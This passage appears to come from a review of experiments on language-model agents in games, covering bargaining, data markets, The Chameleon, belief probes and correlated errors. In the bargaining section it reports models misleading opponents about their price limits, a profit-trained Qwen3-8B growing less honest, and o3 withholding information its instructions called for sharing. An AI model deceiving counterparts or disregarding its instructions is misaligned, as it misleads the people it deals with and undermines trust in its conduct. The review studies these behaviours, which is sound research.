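In *Datamart-Agent*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a simulated market called EvoDM, in which conditions change and participants lack some information, but the equilibrium can still be calculated. They compared language-model agents with this equilibrium using Pass@ε, the share of decisions within a tolerance ε, and the utility gap, which is the difference between an agent's payoff and the equilibrium payoff. Agents with the same average gap can have different pass rates. A platform that chooses medium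 detail nine times and full detail once has an average gap of 0.5 and passes 90 per cent of the time. One that always chooses medium detail but charges 4.5 instead of 5 has the same average gap but never passes at a tolerance of 0.4.

Datamart-Agent gives a language model a memory and a reflection step. The memory is organised as a game tree, a branching record of moves and possible replies, which the agent updates during play. The reflection step uses the market's rules to guide the agent's review of its decisions. The agent had the smallest utility gap of those tested, and its Pass@ε was over 20 per cent higher than that of strong alternatives. Like the calculator that supplied exploration scores to Qwen2.5-7B, these aids improved play without retraining the model, which suggests that some of the other agents' shortfall came from failing to work through the game.

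Neither measure shows whether an agent passed on too much or too little of its users' data. Wu and colleagues also used their agent to explore competition and regulation in markets with no known equilibrium. They call those results exploratory, and there is no benchmark for judging whether the agent played badly.

### Bargaining over a supply contract

A bargainer discloses information through its offers as well as its messages. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, a seller makes goods for 30 a unit, and a buyer resells them for 60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, and the seller considers the two equally likely. They take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, with optional messages, for up to ten rounds. Each round of delay multiplies each side's profit by a discount factor that both sides know. With a factor of 0.9, a profit of 100 agreed in round three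 is worth 81.

A buyer with high demand may want to pass for one with low demand so that the seller asks for less, but it can do this only by placing a small order. After accounting for unsold goods, an order of 80 units creates a joint profit of about 2,160 when demand is high, while an order of 40 creates only 1,200. When demand is low, an order of 40 creates about 960.

Suppose the buyer always receives a fixed fraction of what the seller believes the joint profit to be. If that fraction is half, a high-demand buyer earns 1,080 by revealing its demand and 720 by hiding it. If the fraction is 13 per cent, it earns about 280 by revealing and 365 by hiding. Under these simplified assumptions, hiding is more profitable only when the buyer expects less than about a fifth of the profit. Unlike cheap talk, a small order costs a high-demand buyer something, so a low-demand buyer can place one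 as evidence that its demand really is low.

In the perfect Bayesian equilibrium, the buyer and seller reach agreement in an average of 1.25 rounds across the experiment's conditions. When the buyer makes the first offer, the seller accepts it. When the seller makes the first offer, a high-demand buyer accepts it, while a low-demand buyer makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts. The table compares this benchmark with 2,160 negotiations in which each of nine models played against a copy of itself.

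| | Rounds | Share of possible profit | Share after the cost of delay | Deals that lost one side money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% | none |
| GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-32B | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-14B | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |

The strongest models agreed on the most profitable contracts but took the longest. The discount factors in the prompt determine how much delay reduces profit. A round between language models takes seconds, so a real firm might lose far less by waiting. Some models also made loss-making deals, which is a clearer failure because a side that refuses every offer earns zero and the prompt told agents to reject any contract that would lose them money. GPT-4o-mini made such deals in 36.2 per cent of its negotiations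 and Qwen2.5-14B in 20.0 per cent. The other seven models rarely or never did.

Buyers largely revealed their demand when they made the first offer. High-demand buyers asked for 77.8 units on average and low-demand buyers for 41.6. Buyers in the equilibrium also reveal their demand through their orders, so this disclosure is not excessive. But the models did not adjust to the incentive to hide their demand. According to a language model's classification of the buyers' reasoning, high-demand buyers tried to pass for low-demand ones 13.8 per cent of the time on average. They did so least often when they were impatient and could expect a small share, which is when hiding their demand would benefit them most.

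Sellers that made the first offer proposed 60.5 units on average, about halfway between the two levels of demand, instead of an offer designed to reveal which buyer they faced. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* attributes the slow agreements to this habit. But the habit can't be the whole explanation, because negotiations took about as long when the buyer opened (2.97 rounds) as when the seller did (2.99).

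The models also divided the profit more evenly than they would have in equilibrium. When the buyer was much less patient than the seller, language-model buyers received 40 per cent of the profit, compared with about 13 per cent in equilibrium. When the seller was the less patient side, buyers received 71 per cent instead of 91. The more patient side, which had the stronger bargaining position, therefore received less than its equilibrium share, whether or not it had the private information.

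The averages combine very different results for different companies' models. Buyers received 40 per cent of the profit with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen3-Max buyers took 91 per cent from Qwen3-Max sellers, mainly because the sellers were weak. Qwen3-Max kept only 27 per cent when it sold to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

Messages made only a modest difference to total profit. Agents captured 95.4 per cent of the possible profit when they could send messages and 92.8 per cent when they could exchange only numerical offers. Messages had a larger effect on how some models divided the profit. GPT-5-mini buyers, for example, received 51 per cent without messages and 42 per cent with them.

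A slow agreement may be the mistake of only one side. If a seller will reject the first two offers whatever they are, a buyer that settles in round three may be playing a best response.

### When only one side knows both limits

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) varied which side had private information. A buyer and a seller bargained over everyday goods such as a kilogram of rice. Each had a limit, a maximum price for the buyer and a minimum for the seller. The buyer's limit was always higher, so a deal that benefited both was always possible. In each round, up to a maximum of six, both sent a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint.

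An agent that did not know the other side's limit knew only its possible range. For rice, the seller's limit lay between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's between $2.10 and $3.00. Bargaining theory predicts that if only one side knows both limits, that side captures most of the gains. A seller who knows that the buyer would pay up to $2.40 can hold out for a price just below that, while the buyer does not know the lowest price the seller would accept.

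Language models showed the opposite pattern. The table gives each side's average share of the gains over 80 negotiations per condition, counting a failed negotiation as zero. Both sides always used the same model.

| Model | Buyer, both informed | Buyer, only the seller informed | Seller, both informed | Seller, only the buyer informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.9% | 70.1% | 48.1% | 68.2% |
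| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56.4% | 69.4% | 43.6% | 63.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.3% | 66.1% | 45.5% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.1% | 59.2% | 49.9% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56.1% | 58.3% | 42.6% | 64.3% |

In all ten comparisons, an agent did better when it did not know the other side's limit, although the difference for Qwen3.5-9B as a buyer was small.

The informed agents tended to mislead the other side about their own limits, so they did not lose out by being candid. GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, rated their truthfulness about these limits from 0 for outright lies to 4 for being helpful even against their own interest. The five models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, where 1 means misleading but technically true. In one negotiation, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller whose limit was $1.29 described $1.95 as a fair price. The judge also rated how readily the uninformed agents accepted such claims, and the averages were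 between 2.3 and 2.7, where 2 means critical evaluation and 4 means complete trust. A second judge, GLM 5.2, ranked the experiments almost identically by honesty but classed more statements as outright lies, so the ranking is more reliable than the scores.

The informed side did not benefit from its misleading messages because it made soft offers. An uninformed agent tended to open near the most favourable end of the range it had been told, and in about two thirds of negotiations the other side could never have accepted its first price. For example, a buyer might open at $1.25 when the seller's limit is $1.50. The buyer's ignorance then works like a public commitment to a low price. A seller who knew the buyer's true limit could have responded with an equally extreme demand, but informed agents opened less aggressively and conceded more than they did when both sides were informed.

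Messages explain part of the uninformed party's advantage, but only when that party is the buyer. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues removed the messages from GPT-5.2's negotiations, the uninformed buyer's advantage fell by about half, while the uninformed seller's barely changed.

The concessions in the table may not have been mistakes. The theory that favours the informed side concerns similar but not identical bargaining rules, and the researchers compared prices with an equal split rather than with an equilibrium of their own game. A seller who knows that a buyer could pay $2.40 still doesn't know whether the buyer will. If the buyer would walk away from any price above $1.80, conceding to $1.80 is a best response. Testing the informed models against programs with known strategies would show how much they gave up.

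Training can make a model exploit its position. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to maximise its own profit as either a buyer or a seller who knew both sides' price limits. The trained buyer lowered the average price by about 45 per cent of the available gains. The trained seller raised it by 35 or 47 per cent, depending on the training method. With the second method, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyers lost money, and the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell by 28 percentage points. The trained agents' honesty ratings also fell, by up to 0.72 points, even though the reward depended only on profit.

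### Telling allies without telling an opponent

In the board game The Chameleon, players want to inform some listeners and not others. In *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?*, Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2026) had four language models play it with a list of 16 words. Three players know which word is the secret. The fourth, the chameleon, does not, and the others don't know who the chameleon is. Each player says one word in turn, and then all vote on who the chameleon is. If they identify the chameleon, it may guess the secret word. The informed players win only if they catch the chameleon and it guesses wrong.

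A clue close to the secret shows the other informed players that the speaker knows it, but it also helps the chameleon guess. If the informed players say the same thing whatever the secret is, the chameleon can copy them, and they catch it only by luck, one time in four. A caught chameleon can still win by guessing the secret from 16 words, so the informed players win with probability ¼ × 15/16, or 23 per cent. If each secret instead has its own clues, the chameleon always guesses correctly and the informed players never win.

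The table gives the results of 100 games for each model as the three informed players, with GPT-5 always playing the chameleon.

| Informed players | Caught the chameleon | Caught chameleon guessed the secret | Informed players won |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45% | 93% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 43% | 98% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35% | 83% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29% | 82% | 5% |
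| Qwen3 32B | 23% | 91% | 2% |

Every model won much less often than the 23 per cent baseline for saying nothing useful. GPT-5 caught the chameleon most often but never won, because the chameleon guessed correctly every time it was caught. GPT-5 would have beaten the baseline if those guesses had been wrong a little more than a third of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the chameleon about half as often but won more because its clues revealed slightly less.

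The baseline requires the informed players to agree on a strategy before the game, so it measures what the team could have achieved rather than each player's regret. A player that chose a vague word on its own might attract the others' votes. If two players have already revealed the secret, the third cannot prevent the team's loss, so anything it says is a best response.

### The direction of the errors

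The informed players in The Chameleon revealed too much, and the advisers revealed more than the equilibrium predicts. The bargaining agents in *Used Car Salesbots?* instead misled the other side about their limits. Like the Chameleon players, they gained little from knowing more than their opponents. The advisers are a partial exception, since revealing everything was their most profitable strategy against the program that read their messages.

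Even this weaker pattern has exceptions. In the supply-chain study, the buyer had the private information and, with most models, received a larger share of the profit than it would in equilibrium. Other experiments found errors in both directions. In the Confidence Game, gpt-oss-120b bluffed less than the equilibrium in some situations and more in others, and o3 withheld information from colleagues when its instructions called for sharing.

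Differences between models cannot explain all of this, because two of the experiments used GPT-5.5. As an adviser, it revealed more than any equilibrium allows, even when prompted to maximise its own payoff. It made misleading claims about its limit when bargaining, but still conceded most of the gains to a less informed opponent.

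## Why language models depart from best response

To play a best response, an agent has to observe its situation, form a belief about the other participants, work out which action has the highest expected payoff given that belief, and take that action. In the example with agents A and B, A reads B's report, estimates B's competence, compares three times that estimate with the 1.2 it expects from keeping its vote, and writes "keep" or "delegate". An error in any of these steps can make A keep its vote when delegating has the higher expected payoff. A may also complete every step correctly and still keep its vote because it is pursuing something other than the payoff in its prompt.

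Several of these failures appeared in earlier experiments. gpt-oss-120b was too pessimistic about whether a user would delegate to it, Qwen2.5-7B explored too little partly because it could not reliably calculate exploration scores, and o3 withheld information that it was able to share. The experimenters located these problems by asking the model for its belief, giving it the result of a calculation, or taking over one side of an exchange. Researchers can also look for the belief inside the model.

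### What a model represents and what it states

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* compares a model's internal activity with its statements about its opponent and with its actions. Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b played repeated two-action games against an opponent that chose at random with fixed probabilities, a three-player poker game with 20 cards, and The Chameleon.

As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers represents the text as lists of numbers. Sobotka and colleagues recorded the numbers in one layer at the end of the prompt, just before the model chose its action. They trained a *linear probe*, which uses weighted sums of these numbers to predict a hidden fact, such as the opponent's card. They tested the probe on games not used in training. Separately, they gave the model the same history and asked it for the hidden fact.

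The probes were more accurate than the models' own statements in four of five comparisons. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, where the researchers had no trained probe and instead compared the model's activity with its representation of each candidate word. Stated beliefs can therefore understate the information a model has available when it acts, which weakens any test that relies on them alone.

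A probe might compute the answer itself instead of reading one the model has already computed. To check for this, the researchers trained the same kind of predictor directly on the payoffs and past moves in Llama's prompts. It did almost as well as the probe at estimating how often the opponent chose each action, which is close to a simple count. But it did no better than chance at finding the Nash equilibrium or identifying which of two types the opponent belonged to. The probe did clearly better on both, so Llama had already done some of the inference in those cases.

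Models formed less accurate beliefs when they had to combine several inferences. When the prompt described two possible opponents with one strategy each, probes of the larger models identified the right opponent more than 75 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell below 65 per cent when each opponent had one strategy for red rounds and another for blue rounds. The models also updated their beliefs too little on new evidence as a game went on. The stated beliefs of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same decline, but more slowly.

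Telling a model more about its opponent did not reliably improve its play. A further test measured how often each model chose the best response to the opponent's true type. The rate fell when the prompt listed four possible strategies instead of two. For the larger models, it was highest when the prompt listed no strategies and gave only the possible payoffs, at 94 per cent for Llama and 86 per cent for Qwen3. Yet this was the version in which the opponent's type was hardest to infer from the opponent's activity. The models may have reacted directly to the opponent's past moves, or the listed strategies may have distracted them. The versions also posed different inference problems, so the result does not show that the extra information worsened play.

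### From belief to action

In the two-action games, the models lost payoff mostly when choosing an action, after they had formed a belief about the opponent. Best responses to the beliefs that the probes decoded would nearly always have earned more than the models' actual choices. Llama's choices achieved only 34.4 per cent of the possible improvement over random play. Difficult inference cannot explain the shortfall, because the belief in these games is little more than a count of the opponent's moves, and acting on it requires comparing two expected payoffs.

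One cause was Llama's preference for the letter A. Llama often gave A a probability above 0.9 when A was the best response to its decoded belief, but the probability it gave B when B was the best response was lower and varied widely. Llama still preferred the letter A when the researchers swapped the labels.

To test whether the decoded beliefs influence choices, Sobotka and colleagues altered the models' internal activity in the direction the probe associated with a different belief. In about 70 per cent of trials in the two-action games, the change moved a model's choices closer to those it made when the new belief was true; chance would give 50 per cent. The same method had almost no effect on gpt-oss-20b in poker. The models may base their choices partly on information the probe does not capture. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed their choices much more, but did not consistently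 raise their payoffs.

Newer models do better in simple games. In just 8.5 per cent of games with two actions, GPT-5.4 mini would have earned more by playing the best response to its stated belief, though the figure rose to 28.1 per cent with three actions. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason in writing before answering, showed little preference for particular letters.

The last step can also fail on its own when a strategy calls for random choice. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on a task with no opponent and no payoffs. The prompt told the model to choose one of two letters with a given probability, such as a quarter, and the other letter the rest of the time. No model did this reliably, even when it could see its previous choices. A random number generator helped greatly.

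Averages can hide this failure. In one game, the equilibrium was to choose each of two actions half the time. Gemma 4 chose whichever action the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies. It still chose each action exactly half the time on average, because Foster had reversed the order in half of the prompts. This habit doesn't lower the model's payoff against an equilibrium opponent, but it is easy to exploit, like always choosing rock in rock-paper-scissors.

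### A different objective

The explanation so far assumes that the agent tries to maximise the payoff in its prompt. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang propose that agents in repeated games also give weight to other agents' payoffs. In one of their games, two agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro each choose a quantity *x* and earn *x* × (15 − total quantity). The Nash equilibrium is for both to choose 5, which earns them 25 each. If both choose 3.75, they earn 28.1 each, but either could then earn 31.6 by raising its quantity to 5.625.

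When the prompt told agents to maximise their immediate payoff, they gave best responses and moved to the Nash equilibrium. With several rounds and a setting in which both sides could gain, they moved towards the highest joint payoff. Yao and colleagues describe agent *i* as maximising

Vᵢ = πᵢ + θᵢ Σⱼ π̂ᵢⱼ − (γᵢ/2) Σⱼ (xᵢ − xⱼ)²

Here πᵢ is the agent's own payoff and π̂ᵢⱼ is its estimate of agent j's payoff. The weight θ measures concern for others' payoffs, and γ measures a preference for choosing similar quantities. The agent maximises only its own payoff if both are zero, and the total payoff if θ is 1 and γ is 0.

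With two agents, the quantity that maximises agent 1's V satisfies

15 − 2x₁ − x₂ − θx₂ − γ(x₁ − x₂) = 0

An observed choice therefore implies a value of θ once γ is known. In round two, agent 1 cut its quantity to 4 while agent 2 stayed at 5. If γ is zero, agent 1's choice implies a θ of (15 − 8 − 5)/5 = 0.4. By round five, both agents had reached 3.75, which implies a θ of 1. When the researchers made the opponent raise its quantity to 5.625, agent 1 retaliated by returning to 5, then went back to 3.75 after the opponent cut its quantity sharply. Near the end of the game, one agent chose 4.5. In the last round, the other chose 5.25, which is the exact best response to 4.5 and implies a θ of zero.

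This explanation has trouble accounting for the last round. An agent that valued the other's payoff for its own sake would still value it then, whereas an agent that wanted only the highest total for itself, and expected its partner to reciprocate, would cooperate early and stop at the end. Yao and colleagues therefore let θ shrink in proportion to the number of rounds left. In a ten-round game, their rule caps θ at 0.6 in round five and 0.2 in round nine, but they fitted values of 1 and 0.6. Each choice also gives only one equation for two unknown weights.

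Some of the cooperation may result from the prompt's instructions. In a second game, agents bid for shares of a resource. The cooperative prompt explained that lower bids would benefit everyone, suggested a low bid as a signal, and told the agent to punish exploitation. When the prompt asked only for a high total over several rounds, agents changed their actions very slowly.

### Telling the explanations apart

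Suppose A keeps its vote after B honestly reports a competence of 0.8. A may believe that B's competence is below 0.4. It may believe the report but miscalculate. Or it may value something about keeping its vote, such as control over the task, at more than the 1.2 it gives up. A makes the same choice in all three cases, but it should respond differently in each if the experimenter changes the situation.

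| Change | Wrong belief | Wrong calculation | Different objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt gives B's true competence | delegates | keeps its vote | keeps its vote |
| The prompt also gives A's expected payoff from each action | delegates | delegates | keeps its vote |
| Only B's payoff changes | no effect | no effect | may change its choice |

The test in the last row detects only an objective that includes B's payoff, and it works only if the change does not affect B's behaviour. Malenfant's scripted game fixed the partner's behaviour and stated the payoffs, so it is close to the test in the second row. Fable 5 still gave up income to protect the other agent's case, which is much stronger evidence of a different objective than cooperation in a repeated game would be.

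A similar test could show whether the agents of Yao and colleagues give weight to the other player's payoff. Each agent would play against a program that chose 3.75 in every round, whatever the agent did, and the prompt would make this clear. An agent that maximized only its own payoff would choose 5.625 in every round, while one that also gave weight to the program's payoff would choose less. However, a prompt that supplies a belief or a calculation can also change how the model approaches the problem, which limits what the test can show.

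### Noisy choice and limited depth of reasoning

Economists often explain people's departures from equilibrium without assuming a different objective. In a *quantal response* model, which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995, a player chooses better actions more often but not always. In the usual logit form, the probability of action *a* is

P(a) = exp(λU(a)) / Σ_b exp(λU(b))

where U is expected payoff and the sum runs over all available actions. If λ is zero, the player chooses at random. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) proves a limit on the payoff that such a player loses, and as λ grows its choices approach a best response.

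If B's competence is 0.8, delegating is worth 2.4 to A and keeping the vote is worth 1.2. With λ = 1, A delegates with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1.2)) = 0.77, for an expected loss of 0.28. If B's competence is 0.41, the two options differ by only 0.03, so A delegates with probability 0.51 and its expected loss is 0.015. Noisy choice therefore predicts more frequent mistakes when the difference in payoff is smaller.

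The fitted value of λ is not a general measure of a model's rationality. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) points out that multiplying every payoff by ten divides the fitted λ by ten. The sampling temperature also affects a model's choices through the same kind of formula, so the estimate depends on both the model's preferences and a software setting.

Limited depth of reasoning produces more systematic errors. In *level-k* models, a level-0 player acts naively, for example by choosing at random. A level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026), a review of research on the differences between people and language models, reports that people typically reason one or two levels deep.

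Foster's main experiment can be used to compare the two accounts. Row wants the players' choices to match and Column wants them to differ. In the version below, each cell gives Row's payoff, then Column's, in multiples of a base prize.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | 8, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Row plays Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

In equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time and Column plays Left one time in eight, so each leaves the other indifferent. With reasoning switched on, all six models played Top between 95 and 99.7 per cent of the time, and 96 per cent of people played Top in the original experiment.

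Suppose both players follow the logit rule with the same λ, and each correctly anticipates the other's probabilities. With λ = 1, Row plays Top 84 per cent of the time and Column plays Left 33 per cent of the time. No value of λ makes Row play Top more than about 85 per cent of the time, so noise alone cannot explain the models' choices under these assumptions. Limited depth of reasoning fits Row's behaviour better. A level-1 Row expects Column to choose at random, which makes Top worth 4.5 and Bottom 1.5, so Row always plays Top.

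Row's choice of Top may still have been correct, because Top is the best response whenever Column plays Left more than one time in eight. As Column, GPT-6 Luna played Left 23.1 per cent of the time and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 46.9 per cent, so always playing Top would be a best response to either.

Noisy choice and limited depth of reasoning can also be combined in one explanation. *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (2025) studied people who took turns choosing whether to end a game or let it continue. Adding noisy choice to a model of limited-depth reasoning improved the model's fit in every class of game in the study.

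Foster found that language models departed from the equilibrium of a published game in much the same way as people did. This counts against Teo's argument that models avoid human limits in well-known games because they can retrieve published solutions. Teo's review also gives little indication of how much people and models differ, since most of the abstracts it draws on do not report comparable magnitudes. In its clearest comparison of cooperation, which is second-hand, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65 per cent of the time in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in 2023, and people 37 per cent. The human results came from other studies, and the comparison is weak evidence about current models.

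### Sampling one hypothesis at a time

An agent that chooses badly at first may still play well in the long run. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, proves that certain agents approach a Nash equilibrium without special training. They keep a list of possible strategies for their opponents and update the probability of each as they observe play. They then draw one strategy at random according to those probabilities and play a best response to it, rather than weighing all of them. Kang calls this *posterior-sampling best response*.

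Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to have a competence of 0.8 or 0.3. Delegating has an expected value of 1.65 and keeping the vote 1.2, so A should always delegate. A sampling agent draws one of the two values and acts on it, so it delegates only half the time and expects 1.425, a loss of 0.225. If it becomes 99 per cent sure that B's competence is 0.8, it delegates 99 per cent of the time and its expected loss falls to about 0.012.

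The theorem concerns games that repeat without end, in which everyone sees all past actions and later payoffs count for less. It rests on several further assumptions:

- The opponents' true strategy is on the agent's list, with a probability above zero.
- As play continues, the agent rules out every strategy on the list that would call for different decisions from the true one.
- The agent updates its probabilities correctly, finds an exact best response to the strategy it draws, and carries out the resulting plan.
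- The game is not one of a class called MM\*, in which every player would do worse by openly committing to one action than its opponents could otherwise force it to do. This class includes rock-paper-scissors and also Foster's game.

The proof first bounds the loss from sampling. If payoffs run from 0 to 1 and the agent gives probability pₖ to strategy k, its expected loss is at most 1 − Σpₖ², the chance that two independent draws give different strategies. Drawing a different strategy does not always matter, because two strategies may call for the same decisions. Once the agent has ruled out the strategies that would change its decisions, it loses almost nothing by sampling.

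Because the true strategy is on the list, an earlier theorem implies that the agent's predictions become accurate along the path that play takes, though they may stay wrong about situations that never arise. Each agent then gives a nearly best response to a nearly correct forecast, and Kang uses a result by Norman to show that play from then on is close to an approximate Nash equilibrium. Kang's result does not determine which equilibrium it will be, and in the prisoner's dilemma, for example, it could be permanent defection.

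Kang tested the idea with two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B in five repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a market where a seller can cheat on quality. One version of the agent chose its move directly, with reasoning switched off, a second predicted the opponent's next move and then responded, and a third used posterior sampling. The table shows the share of rounds 190 to 200 in which play matched the target, over 20 runs of each game.

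| Target | Direct choice | Predict, then respond | Posterior sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any equilibrium action | 100% in four games, 0% in one | 100% | 100% |
| A specific cooperative plan | 0% | 0% | 99.5–100% |
| The same plan, with payoffs unknown | 0–10% | 0–15% | 73–79% |

Predicting one move ahead was enough to reach some equilibrium, but not to sustain cooperation that depends on future rewards and punishments. In the cooperative tests, however, the prompt described the plan and encouraged every agent to expect its opponent to follow it. In the posterior-sampling version, the model only picked the opponent's likely strategy from a short list, and a program then simulated the possible replies and chose the one with the highest payoff.

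The program therefore handled the step from belief to action, where Sobotka and colleagues found the largest losses. Kang's results are evidence that a language model combined with a program can play well, but much weaker evidence that a model would play well alone. The theorem also requires correct updating, which is doubtful in long games because the models that Sobotka and colleagues tested reacted less and less to new evidence. The theorem gives no time by which play must settle down. Kang measured play after 190 rounds, whereas the simulated company of Yadav and colleagues ran for only 20.

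## How deviations accumulate over repeated play

Kang's theorem concerns where play ends up in the long run, but many groups of agents interact for only a few dozen rounds. One early mistake can affect most of those rounds. In the ten-round example, a single wrong choice halved A's payoff because B refused to deal with A afterwards. Several experiments have found groups of language models far from equilibrium after repeated play, but few show that one agent's mistake caused later mistakes.

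### How one choice changes later ones

An agent's choice can change what others observe. Suppose agent C uses the results of agent B's past tasks to decide whether to delegate to B. If agent A wrongly keeps its vote instead of delegating it to B, and B gets no work, C learns nothing new about B and may make the same mistake.

A choice can also change what others believe about the agent that made it, which is why B refused to deal with A. This damage may be temporary. In the repeated quantity game of *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, the agent that retaliated against a high quantity cooperated again once its opponent cut back. The researchers set both of the opponent's moves, so they could tell that the agent was responding to those moves.

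A mistake may move the group into a different stable pattern. In Malenfant's game with a query cost of 0.10, joint querying lasts only while each agent is at least 90 per cent sure that the other will query. If one agent fails to query once and its partner's confidence drops to 80 per cent, the partner should stop querying, and then the first agent should stop too. From that point both play best responses, so their regret in each round would be zero, but each earns 0.20 less per round than when both queried.

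This is an example of *path dependence*, meaning that where play settles depends on early events as well as on the rules. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) defines an equilibrium's *basin of attraction* as the set of starting points from which play leads to it. The basin for joint querying is small because both agents must begin with high confidence in each other.

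*How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) points out that when language models settle into recurring prices, those prices are not necessarily an equilibrium. It proposes testing this by changing a move and observing what happens next.

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) came close to such a test by changing the prompt instead of a move. Its agents played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The researchers described the same strategic character in two formats, one plain and one more descriptive, and ran each version 30 times. Against four fixed programs, changing the format shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by an average of 27 percentage points. When GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself, the rate fell 75 points, from 98 to 23 per cent.

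Interaction also enlarged the effect by 46 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 29 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but reduced it by 9 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The experiment shows that the prompt caused the change in whole runs, but it does not isolate the part due to agents reacting to each other. Three of the four programs ignored the model's moves, while the copy reacted to them and also had the changed prompt.

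### When errors cancel and when they add up

Suppose ten agents each estimate B's competence, with a typical error (standard deviation) of 0.1, and A uses the average. If the errors are independent, high estimates tend to offset low ones, and the typical error of the average is only 0.032. In general, if each of n estimates has an error variance of s² and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is

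s² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

If the agents' errors have a correlation of 0.2, the typical error of the average is 0.053. Adding more agents cannot bring it below 0.045, because averaging doesn't remove an error they share. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) derives the same kind of limit for agents that share a base model.

Copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), three copies of a model judged the same teammate in the card game Hanabi. With the Claude models, all three were wrong together 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent, and with GPT-5.4-mini they were wrong together 3.5 times as often. Some of this excess may come from hard cases, which can mislead unrelated judges too.

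Using different models does not guarantee independent errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that models from different companies choose the same wrong answers more often than chance predicts. Communication can also make errors more alike. In *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026), agents that debated or passed answers along a chain were often more likely to succeed or fail together than agents that answered separately.

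Shared habits help when agents gain by making the same choice and hurt when they gain by making different ones. *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) tests the second case with the Minority Game. Eleven agents repeatedly choose one of two sides, and those on the less popular side earn 1 while the others lose 1. If every agent flips a fair coin, the average payoff is about −0.25 and no agent can gain by doing anything else, so coin-flipping is an equilibrium. The researchers mixed Gemini 3.1 Pro with the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In the table, volatility is the variance of the difference in the number of agents on each side, relative to what coin-flipping would produce.

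| Pro agents out of 11 | Pro's payoff | Flash-Lite's payoff | Correlation between Pro agents | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | −0.26 | – | 1.00 |
| 1 | −0.13 | −0.25 | – | 0.89 |
| 3 | −0.27 | −0.24 | 0.22 | 0.97 |
| 6 | −0.46 | −0.13 | 0.25 | 1.60 |
| 11 | −0.40 | – | 0.16 | 2.59 |

Eleven Flash-Lite agents did about as well as coin-flippers, and eleven Pro agents did much worse. Each pair of Pro agents had a correlation of only 0.16, but the effect adds up across all the pairs. For eleven identical agents, the formula gives a volatility of 1 + 10 × 0.16 = 2.6, almost exactly the measured value.

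A single Pro agent seemed to do better than its rivals, but the difference could have been due to chance. Six Pro agents did clearly worse. Chong and colleagues calculated that six agents with a shared rule would lose about as much even if the rule ignored the other players, because six agents out of eleven are the majority whenever they choose the same side.

Giving every agent a private random number reduced the correlation among six Pro agents from 0.25 to 0.09, but they still earned 0.24 less than the Flash-Lite agents. The Pro agents made little use of the number, as only 58 per cent of their choices matched a simple rule based on it, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Each setup had only one to three runs, with 50 rounds analysed in each, so the exact payoffs could easily change in a larger study.

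### Forecasting what everyone else will do

In some markets, a product is worth more to each user if more people use it, so an agent's best response depends on how many others it expects to join. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Machines Meet Each Other*, illustrate this *network effect* with six scholars deciding whether to attend a conference. The scholars value the trip itself at 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, respectively. Attending costs 4.4, and each scholar who attends gains 0.5 for every other scholar who does.

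If the four scholars who value the trip most go, the one who values it at 3 gets 3 + 3 × 0.5 − 4.4 = 0.1, just enough to make attending worthwhile. A fifth, who values it at 2, would get 2 + 4 × 0.5 − 4.4 = −0.4 and stays at home. If everyone expects these four to attend, they do, which economists call a *fulfilled expectation equilibrium*.

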